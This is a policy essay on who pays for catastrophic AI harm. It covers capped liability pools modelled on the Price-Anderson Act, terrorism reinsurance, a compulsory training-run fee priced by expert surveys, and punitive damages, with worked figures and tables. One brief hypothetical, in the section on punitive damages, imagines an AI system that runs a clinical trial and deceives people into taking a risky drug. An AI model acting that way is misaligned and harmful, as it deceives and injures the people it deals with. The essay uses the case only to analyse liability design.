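In the report, $500 million is the insurance layer for nuclear power, and the "low tens of billions" of dollars is the size of catastrophe that the report suggests private markets could absorb with difficulty. CSIS says the report sketches an AI scheme with roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the report does not propose a developers' pool of that size, and it describes the proportions in its diagram of AI cover as illustrative. The two figures are plausible starting points for an example, but no group of insurers has offered to provide cover in those amounts.

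Under Price-Anderson, Congress would have to vote for any public money after an accident, although CSIS and the industry report describe the government as backing the nuclear industry's two private layers of coverage. An AI scheme that promised public money in advance would therefore give victims more protection than Price-Anderson does.

### A federal backstop in stages

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages, warning that a backstop created without data on AI risks would be "authorized in the dark". The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state insurance regulators would identify which losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress could then decide how much the industry should pay before public money became available.

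The staging would help Congress avoid covering losses that private insurers would have covered anyway. But a database of ordinary incidents would not show how likely a catastrophe is, so Congress would still have to guess at the risk that mattered most for the backstop.

CSIS also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance developed well enough that nobody needed it. The government would then make no payments, but it would still have borne the risk of having to make them. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the government would have to pay $50 billion, its promise would be worth $50 million a year to whoever would otherwise bear the loss.

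### Terrorism insurance as a subsidy

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act shows the risk that a free government backstop will outlast its planned term. After September 11, many insurers excluded terrorism from commercial property policies. Lenders often required terrorism cover, so some construction projects stopped. In 2002 Congress made insurers offer it again and promised to share their losses. The act was supposed to last three years, but Congress kept extending it, and the 2019 extension runs until the end of 2027.

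An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year on the types of policy the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in these premiums and an attack costs it $1.2 billion. It pays its $200 million deductible and another $200 million, and the government pays $800 million. Once losses from all attacks in a year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay more.

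Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, the government must recover some of its spending, and may recover more, through a surcharge on commercial policyholders across the country. The owner of a warehouse in Nebraska could therefore help pay for damage from an attack on a skyscraper in New York. The surcharge reduces the cost to taxpayers, but it does not make an insurer pay more for taking bigger risks.

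The industry report calls the program a "straight subsidy" and says there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky (2011) found that American insurers diversified their terrorism cover much less than their property cover, and suggested that free federal reinsurance was the reason. An insurer that keeps the premiums but not the worst losses has less reason to spread its risks. This evidence is about insurers and does not show that building owners took fewer precautions against terrorism.

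The subsidy may still have been better than no program. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an important industry after a disaster. A program that makes insurers pay the first part of the loss can therefore cost taxpayers less than an improvised rescue. Britain set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombings drove reinsurers from the market. But Pool Re charges insurers for reinsurance and builds up a fund that pays claims before the Treasury does.

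### Pricing the public layer

Trout would require developers to pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and experts' estimates of the chance of a disaster. In return, the government would indemnify them for risks that private insurers would not cover.

Experts might answer carelessly, and developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and predicts what others will say, and people earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of respondents put the risk above 1%, but respondents on average expected only 10% to do so, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest. To remove the conflict of interest, the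 government could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

The method could draw out what experts know, but it cannot correct an error that nearly all of them share. A fee based mainly on computing power would also repeat the flaw Trout finds in the old nuclear fees, which depended on a plant's size. A developer that made its model safer would pay a lower fee only if the experts' estimates distinguished its model from others of the same size.

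Trout would use the fees to add public money to the safety research that developers chose to fund. If each developer *i* contributed *c*ᵢ to a project, the project would receive

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + ... + √*c*ₙ)²

If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $20 million, for a total of $25 million. A single developer that gave $5 million would get no extra money. The formula therefore favors research that several developers find useful but none has enough reason to fund alone. The scheme would need rules to stop developers from contributing to one another's projects just to collect the subsidy.

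### What five developers would pay

Suppose five developers join a scheme with a retention of $500 million and a pool of $20 billion. The developer that causes an accident, or its insurer, pays the retention. All five then share the next $20 billion equally through retrospective premiums, whoever caused the accident. Their combined liability stops at $20.5 billion. For a loss of *L* billion dollars that exceeds the retention, each developer pays into the pool

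min(*L* − 0.5, 20) ÷ 5

| Loss | Paid from the retention | Each developer pays into the pool | Total for the developer that caused it | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | $300 million | 0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion | 0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $4 billion | $4.5 billion | $79.5 billion |

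The pool guarantees much more money than a single developer could insure, but it weakens a rich developer's incentive to be careful. The earlier $20 million of precautions halve a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, which saves a fully liable developer $50 million in expected liability. In the pool, the same developer would save only 0.5% of $2.4 billion, or $12 million, so it would not buy the precautions.

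The other four developers would save $9.5 million each, or $38 million altogether, so they would benefit from making the fifth developer take the precautions, or even from helping to pay for them. A mutual could do this by inspecting members and refusing to cover those that fell short. Without such a mutual, an equal pool would combine the dangers of a cap with those of insurance that charges careless customers too little.

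Congress could also divide the pooled loss less equally. If the developer that caused the accident paid half of the pooled loss, a $10 billion accident would cost it $5.25 billion. The precautions would then save it about $26 million, enough for it to buy them without pressure from the other developers. But a financially weak developer would be more likely to default on the larger share.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions another approach, residual liability, in which the rest of the industry pays only what would otherwise bankrupt the responsible company. If one of five developers had $3 billion and caused a $10 billion loss, it could pay all $3 billion and the other four could pay $1.75 billion each. This would keep the richest developers fully responsible for most accidents. But victims might have to wait for a court to establish how much the responsible developer could pay, unless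 the others paid first and recovered the money later.

### Strict liability without a cap

The main alternative is to make developers pay for catastrophes without a cap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would let states do this. It applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Harm that accumulates over 12 months can meet the thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage.

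The bill does not cap damages. It limits the civil penalties a state attorney general can seek to $5 million per violation, but that limit does not apply when an accident disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability or shift it to other companies.

The Future of Life Institute's bill summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when they have no access to the evidence inside a developer's laboratory. Under strict liability they would not need to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill changes the rules abruptly at $1 billion of property damage, as Illinois's SB 3444 does, but in victims' favour.

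The bill does not require insurance or create a pool. If several frontier developers helped build the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could seek contributions from the others. Developers not involved with the model would pay nothing. The table compares what victims would receive under the bill and under the five-developer scheme. The amounts apply if one developer caused the loss, the other four can pay their shares, and neither scheme has insurance or public money beyond what is shown.

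| Loss | What the responsible developer can pay | Victims receive from the capped pool | Victims receive under strict liability without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $20.5 billion | $50 billion |

In the third row, the responsible developer owes $4.5 billion under the pool but can pay only $3 billion. The pool protects victims when the developer has too little money to compensate them, but unlimited liability is better for them when a rich developer causes an enormous loss.

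Congress could combine the two by capping what each uninvolved developer owes at $4 billion and leaving the responsible developer liable for everything. In the last row, the responsible developer would pay $50 billion and the other four would pay $16 billion in total, so victims would receive $66 billion. The uninvolved developers have a strong claim to a cap, because they did not cause the accident and can control a competitor only indirectly. The responsible developer's claim is weaker, especially if membership is compulsory, because Congress would not need to offer a cap to attract members.

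### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The nuclear pool has 95 members, so each would need to pay only about $211 million to raise $20 billion. In a pool of five developers, each would have to pay $4 billion, and the failure of one could leave a large shortfall. If the developer responsible for a $100 billion loss went bankrupt and paid nothing beyond its insured retention, victims would receive $16.5 billion instead of $20.5 billion. But having so few members would also make it practical for an insurer to study each developer closely, and would give each developer much more reason than a reactor owner has to worry about the others.

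The scheme could require developers to hold letters of credit or put money in escrow, but a developer might still leave the industry before a model it had released caused an accident. Its obligation should therefore continue for as long as people use the model. A small developer might also be unable to afford an equal share. The nuclear scheme charges per reactor, so large companies usually pay more, and an AI scheme could do something similar by charging according to revenue or computing power.

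CSIS emphasises that a reactor accident happens in one known place, whereas a fault in a widely used model can cause losses in many places at once. Three developers account for over 80% of business deployments of foundation models, according to the industry report. Channeling liability to the developer partly solves this problem, because an insurer would face one large claim against the developer, up to a fixed limit, instead of thousands of unexpected claims under unrelated policies.

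A more serious problem is that an accident could leave developers unable to pay into the pool. A catastrophe could frighten investors and customers away from every developer just as each one owed $4 billion. Reactor owners can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, unless regulators close their plants too, but developers that depend on investors might not be able to raise the money. Some of the pool should therefore be in place before an accident, as cash, bonds or insurance.

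Causation is also harder to establish. In a short essay on nuclear insurance and AI, Reddy contrasts a reactor failure, which has a clear path to the damage it causes, with a biological attack in which a model's advice was only one of several steps. The attacker might have used two companies' models and a textbook. With an equal pool, it would matter less which developer was responsible, because all five would pay the same share above the retention. Victims would still have to show that a member's model had contributed enough to count as a cause.

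Suppose there is a 40% chance that a $10 billion attack would have failed without the model. Under the usual civil standard, the victims would recover nothing from the developer, because its model probably made no difference. Congress could instead let them recover 40% of the loss, or have courts presume causation if the developer failed to keep adequate logs. The presumption would give developers a reason to keep logs, but it would be unfair if the model ran on someone else's computers.

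That is a common situation with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot see how people use them and cannot withdraw copies that turn out to be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes a frontier developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from such a model for five years after its release. The time limit makes the liability easier to insure, but copies can remain in use long after the five years end. And a company that gives its model away may have too little revenue to pay $4 billion.

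Foreign developers could avoid the scheme too. Tran describes how hard it can be to decide which country's courts and laws should apply when a company in one country builds a product on another country's model. Congress could require any developer that sells access to American customers to join the pool and keep money in the United States. It could not impose this on a foreign developer that only posts its model online. The pool could cover harm from non-members, as Britain's motor insurers jointly compensate the victims of uninsured drivers. But members would object to paying for a competitor that had contributed nothing, so it may be better to cover this harm with public money.

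### Defining the trigger

Every layer needs a rule for when it pays. Trout suggests that lawmakers could base the rule for his liability regime on the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a chemical weapon), or the people and facilities affected. Each option has gaps. For example, a list of technical failures might omit the one that eventually causes a disaster, and a list of threats might not cover a model that destroys a power grid by mistake.

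The dispute over the NotPetya attack shows how a vague rule can lead to years of litigation. In June 2017, malware that Western governments attributed to the Russian military spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded "hostile or warlike" acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, finding that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a company uninvolved in the fighting. According to CSIS, the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

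The insurance industry could afford the insured losses from the attack, which Trout puts at $3 billion in total. He notes that cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums, and takes this as evidence that they had priced the risk well. But Merck claimed on its property insurance, so the cyber figures don't include its claim. The case suggests that a risk can look well priced in one part of the market because insurers in another part are unknowingly covering it.

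CSIS wants the law to specify in advance the kind of model failure that qualifies, the minimum loss, and the official who decides whether an event meets the criteria. Under the terrorism program, the Treasury secretary decides. Giving the decision to a politician avoids some litigation, but victims might wait while the government weighed the cost or embarrassment of certifying a disaster. A technical agency with a deadline would be better, and its decision should affect only whether public money is available. The pool could start paying without certification, as soon as proven losses exceeded the retention.

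The law also has to define which losses count as one event. Suppose a fault in one model costs 10,000 businesses $1 million each over three months. If this is one event, the developer pays $500 million and the pool pays $9.5 billion. If it is 10,000 events, every loss falls within the retention, so the developer owes all $10 billion and the pool pays nothing. If the developer had only $3 billion, this second definition would leave victims $7 billion short. A rule that combined all losses from the same fault within 12 months would usually prevent this, although lawyers would still argue about whether two failures had the same cause.

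### What business partners can settle by contract

A developer, its cloud provider and the companies that deploy its models could use reciprocal indemnities to divide their own losses. Suppose a faulty model sends destructive commands through a deployer's software and causes $1 billion of damage.

| Who suffers the loss | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 million | Developer |
| Cloud provider | $60 million | Cloud provider |
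| Deployer | $80 million | Deployer |
| People and businesses outside the contract | $850 million | $500 million from the retention, $350 million from the pool |

Each of the five developers would pay $70 million into the pool. The three business partners would avoid disputing whether the model, the servers or the software was to blame, and would leave the pool's money to outsiders. In a $100 billion accident, any money a cloud provider took from the pool would reduce the amount available to people who had never agreed to use AI.

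The agreement would also need to bind the companies' insurers. Otherwise the deployer's insurer could pay the $80 million and then sue the developer for it, restarting the dispute the companies had tried to avoid. Companies can prevent this by having their insurers waive the right to sue the other parties.

As with the railroads, a contract that looks equal can favour one side. The deployer in this example loses $80 million because of a fault in the developer's model, while the developer loses only $10 million of its own property. But deployers can switch suppliers if a model keeps damaging their systems. Trout finds that this market pressure makes companies more careful about harming customers than about harming strangers. Waiving claims between business partners is therefore safer than limiting what outsiders can recover. Small deployers with little choice of supplier may still need an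 exception for gross negligence.

Outsiders still need the retention and the pool, because the companies' agreements don't bind them or add money for their claims. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also override those agreements if a partner suffered catastrophic harm and wanted to sue under the bill, so developers could not rely on the agreements for the largest losses.

### Conditions for keeping the cap

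If Congress did cap the responsible developer's liability, it could make the cap conditional. The most important condition would be proof that the developer could pay its retention and its share of the pool. Others could include:

- outside tests for specified dangers before release, by verifiers the developer did not choose
- secure containment when testing a model's dangerous capabilities
- records that let investigators trace a model's role in an accident
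- prompt reports of serious incidents, which Illinois now requires within 72 hours
- access for the mutual's inspectors, including after major updates.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments could demand payments, better security and more transparency from developers in return for a backstop. It also suggests that governments could share summary scores from classified tests with insurers, which would help them price the risk of biological weapons or cyberattacks without seeing the secret details.

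Conditions on the cap should concern conduct that inspectors can check and that matters to safety, so that a developer does not lose the cap for filing a form late. Ohio's HB 628 offers one possible list of grounds for losing protection. According to CSIS, a verified developer would lose its presumption of care for intentional misconduct, for materially misleading the verifier, or for concealing a material risk discovered after verification. The bill requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which could be difficult to find in a developer's internal records.

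A better list of grounds for losing the cap would add recklessness, gross negligence, and a serious breach of a safety condition that contributed to the accident, and would use the ordinary standard of proof. These changes would make it harder for a developer to know whether its cap would hold, but only the responsible developer and its shareholders would bear that uncertainty. The insurance would be no harder to price, because the insurer's policy would still stop at $500 million, and the other developers would still owe no more than $4 billion each.

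The pool should still pay victims when a developer loses its cap. If an insurer could refuse to pay because the developer had lied on its application, victims of the worst developers would get the least money. The insurer and the pool should pay first and then recover the money from the developer. Victims should also be paid in full before the other developers are repaid, so a reckless developer with $50 billion that causes a $100 billion accident should first pay victims whatever the pool has not covered.

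## Who bears losses above the cap

In the five-developer example, a $100 billion accident exhausts the retention and the pool and leaves $79.5 billion unpaid. The cap stops victims from suing the developers for the rest. Suppose $80 billion of the damage is in the United States and $20 billion is elsewhere, and every claimant receives 20.5 cents on the dollar. Suppose also that victims' own property, health and life insurance covers $20 billion of the unpaid losses, including $2 billion abroad. The table shows who bears the $79.5 billion under four government policies.

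| Government policy | Victims' insurers | American taxpayers | American victims | Victims abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | $20 billion | 0 | $45.6 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Congress chooses to pay half of Americans' uninsured losses | $20 billion | $22.8 billion | $22.8 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Must pay all of Americans' uninsured losses | $20 billion | $45.6 billion | 0 | $13.9 billion |
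| Must pay every claim above the cap | 0 | $79.5 billion | 0 | 0 |

The insurers' share could be much smaller. If their policies excluded AI, the victims would bear the $20 billion in the first row. Insurers that do pay can raise later premiums, which passes some of the cost to customers who had no connection to the accident.

In the last row, taxpayers also reimburse the insurers, because an insurer that has paid a customer usually takes over the customer's claim. This would be generous to companies that had collected premiums for the risk. Congress avoided it after September 11 by deducting insurance payments from the fund's awards.

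Even if Congress votes no compensation for victims, taxpayers pay for emergency services and public hospitals. Trout counts such help, along with favourable loans or contracts for the companies responsible, as a source of "charity hazard", the tendency to take less care because the government will step in. He found little of it after Deepwater Horizon, although the companies did rely on the government's emergency response. He also notes that a bailout is less likely when a disaster provokes a regulatory backlash.

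A bailout would not necessarily help victims. Japan's rescue of TEPCO paid for compensation because the company's liability had no limit. Once an American developer had paid its capped share, public money to keep it in business would not cover the $79.5 billion in losses above the cap.

The table also leaves out lost economic output. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. It estimates that September 11 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which $56 billion was for lost lives and property. People who lose their jobs in a slowdown usually have no claim against anyone, whether or not liability is capped.

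### Why people abroad may get less

Congress answers to American voters, so people abroad are the least likely to receive public money. Tran describes other obstacles: compensation standards differ between countries, and some have few insurers.

An American cap also would not bind foreign courts. The EU's product liability directive forbids such limits, so a European court could award injured people their full losses and let them collect from the developer's European assets. Victims in a country where the developer had no assets would have to ask an American court to enforce their judgment, and that court might refuse to enforce any amount above the cap.

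In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) raises the same problem in reverse, where a foreign developer harms people in a country where it has no assets. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Such a treaty would help people abroad in this example only if the United States agreed to enforce awards above its own cap.

### Dividing too little money

The simplest way to share the pool is to pay every claimant the same proportion of their loss. A family with a $1 million loss would receive $205,000. The administrator could instead pay for deaths and injuries first. If those claims came to $30 billion, the injured and bereaved would receive 68% of their losses and property owners would get nothing from the pool. Property owners are more likely to have insurance, but an uninsured shopkeeper who lost everything might need the money more than a rich family with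 life insurance.

Individual hearings would be fairer but too slow for a large fund. The judge who divided the Chatsworth fund spent three months on 122 claimants, and at that pace a million claimants would take about 2,000 years. A large fund would have to use standard awards and hold hearings only for unusual cases.

Some harm also appears late, such as the cancer that survivors of a chemical attack might develop. Suppose another $25 billion of claims arrives after ten years, for a total of $125 billion. If the administrator has already paid early claimants 20.5 cents on the dollar, nothing is left for the later ones. To treat everyone equally, it would have to pay 16.4 cents at first and hold back $4.1 billion. It can distribute that reserve later if the illnesses never appear, but it can't easily recover money that early claimants have spent. The Price-Anderson Act requires a court's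 distribution plan to set money aside for injuries that people may discover later.

### Why an unfunded promise is weaker

Congress promised under the Price-Anderson Act to do whatever is necessary, but a later Congress would decide what is necessary and could pay very little without breaking the promise.

Even with a firmer promise, the government can fail to pay on time, because the Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend without an appropriation. The Affordable Care Act said the government "shall pay" health insurers that lost heavily on certain new plans, but Congress then blocked the main source of funds. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed insurers about $12 billion. The ruling came years after the losses, and some insurers had closed by then.

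Suppose a family has $400,000 of uninsured losses, and there is a 50% chance that Congress will pay half. The possible payment is worth $100,000 on average, but the family can't rebuild a house with it, and a bank is unlikely to lend against it. Congress could solve this by passing a permanent appropriation in advance, as it has for most court judgments against the federal government. A cash fund would be safer than an appropriation, but holding $79.5 billion for an accident that may never happen would be expensive.

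*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that a government backstop has the most capacity to absorb extreme losses but is the least politically feasible option in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act. If that is right, the most likely outcome is the second row of the table, and the amount would depend on who the victims are and how Congress feels about the developer.

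Private promises to cover losses have a similar weakness when those losses are correlated. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) considers an AI provider that covers its customers against a failure that would cost each of them $50,000. If the failure hit ten million customers at once, the provider would owe them $500 billion.

### Losses that no fund could pay

American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, an attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, nearly 500 times what the five-developer scheme could pay. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil calls such disasters practically non-compensable, along with human extinction and any catastrophe that stops the legal system from working.

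Existential harms are the most extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. Trout observes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so liability can influence developers only if they pay before the disaster.

A crude estimate of the cost of human extinction values eight billion lives at $10 million each, for a total of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $80 billion.

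### Trout's fee for training runs

Trout's fee for large training runs would charge developers for these risks in advance. It belongs to a compulsory government scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which in its simplest form would work like this:

1. The government sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold must join.
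2. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security estimates the cost of each kind of disaster.
3. Roughly once a year, the government asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size. Developers must answer too, but most respondents are independent.
4. The government multiplies each cost by its estimated probability and sets a scale of fees that lasts until the next survey.
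5. Developers pay the fee for each large training run, and the government indemnifies them for the disasters that private insurers won't cover.

If the experts put the chance that a training run leads to a million deaths at one in 100,000, the fee is $10 trillion × 1/100,000, or $100 million. If better safeguards convinced the experts that the chance was half as large, the fee would fall by $50 million, so a developer would have a reason to spend up to that much on them. For extinction, the government's promise to pay is worthless and the fee is only a tax on risk, a description Trout accepts.

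### How to pay experts for honest answers

Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts earn a bonus when their answer is more common than the group predicted. The main part of that bonus depends on

ln(actual share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 100 experts say whether the risk from a training run is above one in 100,000, and on average they predict that 20% will say yes. In fact, 40% do. At $10,000 a point, each expert who said yes scores ln(40/20), or 0.69, and earns about $6,900. Each expert who said no scores ln(60/80), or −0.29, and loses about $2,900. A second part of the bonus rewards experts whose predictions come close to the actual split.

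Experts do best by answering truthfully, as long as they expect most of the others to do so, because people's own opinions affect their guesses about other people's. A worried expert expects to find more worried colleagues than a relaxed expert does, so she expects yes answers to be more common than the average prediction. A relaxed expert expects the same of no answers.

A bonus of a few thousand dollars would not persuade a developer to admit a risk that adds $50 million to its fee. If the government ignored each developer's answers when it set that developer's own fee, the answers would affect only rivals' fees. Trout likes this because no developer would gain by being the only one to understate the risk, though all would gain if they did it together. He would fine developers that colluded and reward whistleblowers. But the arrangement could tempt a developer to exaggerate the danger of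 its rivals' models.

### How quadratic financing divides the research money

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using the formula that matches developers' contributions. Suppose developer A gives a project $4 million, and B and C give $1 million each. The project receives

(√4 + √1 + √1)² = $16 million

so the government adds $10 million.

At these amounts, one more dollar from A raises the total by $2, and one more dollar from B or C raises it by $4. A therefore stops giving when another dollar of research is worth 50 cents to it, while B and C stop when it is worth 25 cents to each. The last dollar of research is then worth a dollar to the three combined, which is the efficient amount. Without matching, each would consider only its own benefit, and the project would get less money.

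The scheme would need checks for fraud, because a developer that secretly split a $4 million contribution equally among four front companies would get its project $16 million instead of $4 million. The efficiency argument is also based only on what the research is worth to developers. If the fee is too low, safety is worth too little to them, and the project still gets too little money.

### Weil's punitive damages

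Weil would charge developers after smaller accidents that suggest something much worse could have happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking a risky drug. Some fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them for their injuries. It would also pay punitive damages, beyond the victims' losses, for the uninsurable risk it took by deploying the system.

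Let *N* be the expected uninsurable harm when the developer deployed the system, and *q* the chance that the system causes a smaller accident for which the developer has to pay. If the punitive award is *P*, the developer's expected payment is *qP*. For the developer to bear the full risk, that payment must equal the expected harm:

*qP* = *N*, so *P* = *N* ÷ *q*

Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, a loss valued at $10 trillion. Then *N*, the expected loss, is $10 million. If a smaller case like the drug trial had a 10% chance of happening, the award should be $100 million. If the chance was 1%, the award should be $1 billion, because the developer would pay it less often.

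The punitive award depends on what a reasonable developer would have believed at the time, because the smaller accident did not turn into a catastrophe. Weil counts a harm as uninsurable if it exceeds the most a developer could insure, which he thought was about $10 billion under existing policies. A developer that could show it had $100 billion of cover would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harm above that amount.

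Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the award among victims:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*S* is one victim's punitive award, *C*ₚ is that victim's loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. Suppose the drug trial has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of injuries, so *C*ₜ is $2 million. If it does, a patient with a $500,000 injury would receive $10 million × 0.5/2, or $2.5 million, on top of compensation. All the patients together would receive $100 million in punitive awards, which equals *N* ÷ *q*.

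The last part of the formula adjusts for how closely the small harm is related to the large one. *E*ₚ measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this victim's injury, and *E*ₐ is the average across all compensable harms. *E*ₚ is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%. A company would therefore pay little extra for an accident unrelated to catastrophic risk.

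Weil suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system actually did, but this would undermine the formula. In the example, *C*ₜ would be $20 million instead of $2 million, and the award would be only $10 million. With a 10% chance of paying it, the developer's expected cost would be $1 million for a risk that costs everyone else $10 million.

### When the estimates are wrong

The fee and the award both depend on a probability that nobody knows. If experts put the chance that a training run causes extinction at one in a billion, the fee is $80 million. If they put it at one in 1,000, the fee is $80 trillion, which amounts to a ban. Scoring the experts with the Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't establish which estimate is right. If they all share an error and expect one another to make it, they all score zero and the fee is wrong.

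The government could also misprice the fee deliberately. The experts estimate only the probabilities, so officials could lower the estimated cost of each disaster to help the industry, or raise it to stop AI development.

Weil argues that a court knows more after an accident than a regulator does before training. He says juries can make large errors as long as their awards aren't consistently too high or too low. That holds for a developer that can afford the highest awards. Trout thinks awards would vary so much that developers might invest in lawyers rather than safety. But juries would probably hear from many of the same experts as the government, so errors shared by most experts would affect both proposals.

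### When no warning comes

Punitive damages work only if smaller accidents are likely to precede a catastrophe. *The limits of liability* acknowledges that some catastrophes may come without warning. If developers expect no compensable cases, the prospect of punitive awards won't deter them.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the uninsurable risk. Weil recognises this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and says the formula should give heavy weight to the link between the two kinds of harm. In theory, if a developer cuts the chance of a small accident from 10% to 0.1% and leaves the uninsurable risk unchanged, the award rises from $100 million to $10 billion, and the expected payment stays at $10 million. But a developer with only $3 billion could not pay $10 billion, so its expected payment would fall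 to $3 million.

The same limit makes punitive damages a weak tool against extinction. Suppose a developer could pay $50 billion and has a 10% chance of a warning case. Its expected payment is at most $5 billion, which covers an extinction risk of no more than one in 16 million. Insurance would add little, because some states do not allow companies to insure punitive damages. Trout's fee doesn't have this problem, because a developer that can't afford it can't start the training run.

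### Whether courts and caps would allow the awards

Weil does not expect courts to adopt his proposal on their own. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and a developer could create a small risk of catastrophe while taking reasonable care. He thinks legislation is more likely to work, since it could remove the malice or recklessness requirement and developers would get notice before the first accident.

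Weil also writes that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that did not happen. That seems a little too pessimistic, because in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993) the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award for only $19,000 of actual damage, and the lead opinion considered how much harm the company's scheme could have done. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the Court has since become stricter. In 2003 it said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. The $100 million award would stay below that ratio if the patients lost $20 million, but would far exceed it if they lost $2 million. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's awards would be based mainly on the risk to such people.

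A statutory cap could block punitive awards even if the courts accepted them. The passenger rail cap includes punitive damages, and the SAFETY Act bars them. In the five-developer scheme, a $1 billion punitive award would exceed the $500 million retention, so the pool would pay half of the award, and the responsible developer's rivals would bear most of that half. To avoid these problems, Congress would have to exclude punitive damages from both the cap and the pool.

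With that exception, punitive damages could offset part of the cap's effect on care. If the $100 billion accident had a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected unpaid loss would be $79.5 million. With a 10% chance of a warning case, the award for that risk would be $795 million. The award would not compensate the victims of a later catastrophe unless the money went into a fund for them. Scholars disagree about whether to expand punitive damages, since limiting them would make developers easier to insure.

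### Developers, users or taxpayers

Developers have the weakest case for leaving losses above the cap to others. They decide what to build and how carefully to test it, and they keep much of the profit. Weil points out that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits of more capable AI, while outsiders who had no choice bear most of the risk. In the magazine Noema, he compares frontier development to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where the law already makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

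His argument implies that users bear some responsibility too. If the industry sold $300 billion of AI services a year, a 2.65% levy would raise $79.5 billion in ten years, ignoring interest. But a levy imposed after an accident would fall on future customers, who may never have used the model that caused it. It would also charge a careful developer's customers the same rate as a reckless developer's. Developers would pay Trout's fee before any accident, and the fee could vary with the risk. It would not depend on how much people used the model, so a developer could not pass it on as easily as a tax on sales. Prices might still rise later if fewer companies could afford to compete.

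The argument for charging taxpayers is that AI may benefit people who never use it, for example by helping researchers find new medicines. Tran doubts that AI produces a clear public good as vaccination does, and asks why public money should underwrite a private risk. The case for charging taxpayers is much stronger when the government uses AI. If a military system causes the harm, the government made the decision to use it, but the government is usually immune from lawsuits unless it agrees to allow them.

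The government could guarantee that victims are paid without bearing the loss permanently. It could pay the $79.5 billion promptly and recover it from the industry over time, as Canada can after a crude oil disaster. The responsible developer should repay as much as it can before its rivals or their customers pay anything. A levy on worldwide sales would also collect money from customers abroad, so it would be hard to justify spending that money only on American victims.
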